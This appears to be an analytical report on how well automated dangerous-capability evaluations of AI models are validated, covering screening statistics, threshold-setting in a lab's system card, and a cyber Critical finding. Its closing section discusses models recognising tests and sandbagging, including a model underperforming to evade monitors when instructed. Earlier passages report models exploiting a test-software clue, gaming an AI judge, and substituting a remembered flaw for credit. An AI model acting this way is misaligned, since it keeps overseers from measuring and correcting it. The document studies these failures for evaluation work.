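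*Benchmark Early and Red Team Often*, a 2024 proposal by Barrett, Jackson and colleagues, recommends first checking how well a public benchmark's results correlate with those of a confidential red-team assessment by specialists. Researchers would run both on each of a range of models. Developers would use the benchmark as a frequent, cheap screen, and send high scorers to the red team, only if the correlation was substantial.

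The routine part of this proposal has the same weakness as OpenAI's procedure, since only high scorers get a closer look. The initial study reduces much of that weakness because it includes low scorers and would show how many of them the specialists considered dangerous. A developer that adopts the screen without the study is relying on a correlation between scores and specialists' judgments that nobody has measured.

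### What experts miss if they check only the flagged models

Suppose developers run an automated test on 40 models, 10 of which are truly over a capability threshold. The test's *sensitivity*, the share of models over the threshold that it flags, is 80%. Its *specificity*, the share of other models that it leaves unflagged, is 90%.

| | Truly over | Truly under | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 3 | 11 |
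| Not flagged | 2 | 27 | 29 |
| Total | 10 | 30 | 40 |

Experts who investigate the 11 flagged models will confirm that eight are dangerous and clear three. The developers learn that 73% of the flags are right, but they don't learn that two of the 29 unflagged models are also dangerous. Their records would be the same whether the test had missed no dangerous models (a sensitivity of 100%) or ten (44%).

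Medical researchers call this *verification bias*. It also affected the UK AI Security Institute's check of laboratory plans, because experts saw only plans that the autograder had passed. OpenAI says it aims for tests with high precision (the 73% here) and high recall, which is another name for sensitivity. In-depth investigations of flagged models measure only precision, though failing to flag a model that should have been flagged is the more dangerous mistake.

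Experts can also investigate a random sample of the 29 unflagged models. A sample of five has only a 32% chance of including at least one dangerous model that the tests missed, and experts would need to investigate 16 to have an 80% chance. Finding no dangerous models in a sample of five is also weak evidence of safety, because that result is compatible with as many as 12 dangerous models among the 29.

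Five random checks are much better at exposing a test that doesn't work at all. If ten of the 29 were dangerous, the experts would find at least one 90% of the time. A few such checks are therefore worth doing, even though they can't show that a test is good.

### Checking near the threshold, or lowering it

A missed model will often score just below the indicative threshold. If both missed models are among the eight highest-scoring unflagged ones, experts who pick five of those eight at random have an 89% chance of finding at least one, compared with 32% if they pick five from all 29.

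Developers who investigate only the models just below the threshold will never find a dangerous model with a very low score. A dangerous model could score that low if the test software broke or the test left out the skill that makes the model dangerous. A compromise is to pick four of the top eight models and one of the other 21 at random. If the test missed two dangerous models, the chance of finding at least one is then 79% if both are in the top eight and 10% if both are in the other 21. Any estimate of the total number of misses would be very rough, because each dangerous model found in the top group would count as two and one found in the lower group would count as 21.

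Developers could instead lower the indicative threshold, so that more models go to the experts. The second and third rows below show what this might do:

| Indicative threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Models flagged | False alarms | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 90% | 11 | 3 | 2 |
| Lower | 90% | 70% | 18 | 9 | 1 |
| Lowest | 100% | 50% | 25 | 15 | 0 |

Each reduction in the threshold requires seven more investigations and finds one more dangerous model. Investigating seven randomly chosen unflagged models would find about 0.5 dangerous models on average, so lowering the threshold is a better use of experts' time if the scores are informative. If each investigation cost $1.9 million, as the Active Site trial did, finding the extra model would cost about $13 million, but a few weeks of red-teaming would cost far less.

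The table also shows when a test can rule out danger. Before testing, each model has a 25% chance of being over the threshold. With the original threshold, a negative result reduces this chance to 7%, which may be too high if the harm would be catastrophic. With the lowest threshold, a negative result rules that out, but a positive result raises the chance only to 40%. Such a test fits OpenAI's description of evaluations that can rule out a capability but can't establish it.

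A developer without time to investigate might simply add safeguards to every flagged model. A false alarm then hurts users, such as biologists and security staff whose legitimate requests the model refuses. Adding safeguards takes the developer the most effort the first time, because it can often reuse them later. OpenAI, for example, kept Astra's protections for GPT-6.1 Terra. Once good safeguards exist, there is a strong case for a lower threshold for flagging models.

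In practice, nobody knows a test's sensitivity in advance, and one company might release only a few important models a year. Companies would have to pool their results, perhaps through a government institute, to learn much about what their tests miss.

### How OpenAI chose its thresholds for biology

The example assumes the indicative threshold has already been set. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains how the company chose several of its own thresholds, using methods that rely heavily on small groups of experts.

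In one test, models must find the mistakes in 52 unpublished laboratory procedures, with three questions on each. OpenAI gave the test to 12 scientists with PhDs and set the threshold at the 80th percentile of their scores, 36.4%. Astra scored 48.4%, or 63.5% after an adjustment for refusals. A threshold based on expert scores makes intuitive sense, but with only 12 people it depends mainly on the third- and fourth-best scores. A 90% confidence interval for the 80th percentile of such scientists would run from about the group's median score to its highest.

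More basically, a comparison with experts doesn't show how much the model helps a novice, a problem that also came up in the Active Site trial. OpenAI also thinks this test may be nearly saturated and is considering retiring it.

For the Critical threshold in biology, OpenAI uses four tests in which models predict the results of laboratory experiments, at least three of them based on unpublished data:

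| What the model predicts | Indicative threshold | Astra's best result | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| How well variants of a virus shell used in gene therapy assemble | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| How mutations affect a human protein | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Whether certain animal viruses enter different mammals' cells | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| How a virus of bacteria evolves (lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 | – |

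OpenAI drew on a survey of 14 outside experts and internal discussion to set the last three thresholds, and also used a statistical baseline for the fourth. It calls its approach preliminary and admits that setting these thresholds is difficult. Informed opinions about what score would be worrying are a sensible starting point when there is nothing better. But nobody has shown that a model with a score of 0.60 can help an expert design something dangerous, or that a model with 0.40 can't.

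OpenAI has published good reasons to distrust its earlier tests. In one test, models had to identify which of five proteins would bind to a target. Exactly one always did. The test wasn't meant to reveal this, but some versions of the models inferred it from the phrase "single_true" in the test software. A model that used this clue and guessed would be right about 20% of the time. Astra scored 0% and GPT-5.6 Sol 7.6%, so the scores may reflect how the models interpreted the question more than their knowledge of proteins.

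Another test compared the model's DNA designs with a standard program's, and a third AI model judged which were better. OpenAI retired the test partly because a model could improve its score by learning the judge's mistakes. The replacements use laboratory measurements, which removes that problem.

Outside experts have also questioned a response that scored well on an automated test. When SecureBio tested Astra before its release, a response received full marks on one automated test for the first time. SecureBio's experts read the response and found possible problems with its efficiency and reliability, so it was uncertain whether the plan would work in practice. Validation needs comparisons like this one, but a single response can't show how often the marks are too generous.

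### How the decisions were made

In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and use software for its user. The company treated it as High in biology as a precaution, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In February 2026, it also treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, as High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached that threshold. Anthropic had similarly applied its ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 without having established that the model needed them.

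These *precautionary classifications* are sensible when wrongly clearing a model would be much worse than wrongly flagging it. They also let a company act without waiting months for a laboratory trial. However, a precautionary "High" isn't a finding that the model is over the threshold, so it can't be used to check whether the automated scores were right. If companies always act on a suspicion and never return to test it, they will have good safeguards but won't be able to calibrate their automated scores.

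Astra went further than this. In OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, the company said that test results and expert assessments meant it could not rule out Critical. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. On 1 September, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it announced that the model did meet the threshold. The evidence came in three parts:

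1. **An existing benchmark.** Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks.
2. **A fresh benchmark.** OpenAI suspected that Astra had seen some of the flaws in training, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found two flaws that nobody had known about.
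3. **Expert assessments.** Working with experts, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and combined them into complete attacks.

The suspicion about the first benchmark was justified. In one case that OpenAI describes, Astra couldn't exploit the flaw it had been given, so it used a different published flaw that it remembered, and the attempt still counted as a full success. On another benchmark, OpenAI found that the public autograder couldn't reliably determine whether a model had found the intended flaw, and added an AI agent to check the results. OpenAI also retired two tests that it had used for the High threshold, because they were saturated.

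This is a fairly good example of an expert investigation that validates an automated result. The experts tested something close to the definition of Critical, and their findings didn't depend on whether the benchmark was contaminated. The outcome was also clear, since an attack on a real browser either works or doesn't.

The definition requires a model to exploit "many" well-protected critical systems, but the examples in OpenAI's announcement are one browser and one operating system. The announcement omits the number of targets the experts tried, the number of failures and how much help the experts gave. It also gives no indicative threshold for either benchmark, so readers can't tell whether the scores triggered the investigation or only supported it afterwards. Anyone trying to predict the next model's expert result from its scores would have one positive case and little other evidence.

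OpenAI had more reason to publish evidence about Astra's cyber skills than about its biology results, because a Critical rating needs explaining. For biology, most of the evidence available to outsiders is four test scores, all below their thresholds. OpenAI says it is working with outside specialists to refine those tests, but it would be more informative to have specialists investigate Astra's biological abilities as thoroughly as its cyber abilities, despite those scores.

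### When a model knows it is being tested

So far, the misses in the screening example have come from flaws in the test. A model could also score low because it recognises a test and deliberately underperforms, which researchers call *sandbagging*. It could do this without being hostile, for example if it learned in training that people react badly when it shows certain skills.

Models clearly recognise tests, at least sometimes. OpenAI reports that Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, examined Astra before its release. In 41% of samples at a high reasoning setting, Astra mentioned in its written reasoning that it might be in a test, compared with 28% for GPT-5.5. Astra's rate was 51% at the highest setting. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests weren't substantial evidence about how the model would behave elsewhere.

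Realistic tests help reduce models' awareness of being tested. OpenAI also replayed more than 54,000 tasks from its staff's use of coding agents, with Astra in place of the original model. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of these, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original records. The tasks were much more ordinary than Apollo's, so the difference between 9.6% and 41% may have several causes. Realism is also harder to achieve in tests of dangerous skills, because a request to attack a network or plan a hazardous experiment looks like a test.

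These studies mostly measured how Astra behaves, not what it can do. The evidence that it might hide a capability is more limited. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra can underperform strategically without being caught by the company's monitors, but OpenAI found this largely by instructing the model to evade them. The finding therefore doesn't show that Astra does this without being instructed to. Astra's written reasoning is also less informative than its predecessor's, which makes it harder to determine whether it does.

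Even a small amount of sandbagging would make the screening less reliable. Suppose two of the ten dangerous models deliberately underperformed on the test, and it still flagged 80% of the other eight. Its sensitivity would fall from 80% to 64%. The two models could score anywhere below the threshold, so checking models with scores near it, or lowering it, might not catch them. Random checks would sometimes send them to the experts, but the models might recognise the experts' tests and underperform on those too.

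A score that falls when it was expected to rise is a warning sign that is easy to spot. On one of SecureBio's biology tests, Astra scored 62% and the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68%. Chance or a quirk of the test could easily explain the gap, and there is no particular reason to suspect sandbagging here. But when a stronger model does worse than its predecessor on a test of dangerous skills, an expert should probably read the answers before anyone treats the score as reassuring.

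Outside testers can also look for signs of underperformance in the model's reasoning, and OpenAI has given several organisations access to that reasoning for this purpose. This works only while models write down what they intend. If a model recognised a test without mentioning it, testers reading its reasoning couldn't distinguish it from a model that hadn't noticed.

If a model sandbags, the Preparedness Framework calls for either a method of elicitation that overcomes it or a cautious upper estimate of what the model could have scored. The estimate is hard to make because there is no established way to find an upper limit. To overcome the sandbagging, a developer can train the model on correct answers so that it has to show what it knows. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this might work for skills that people can demonstrate, such as exploiting known software flaws. It is less promising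 for skills that nobody can provide examples of. For instance, Astra found browser flaws that its testers didn't know about. If a later model pretended it couldn't find such flaws, the testers would have no correct answers to train it on.
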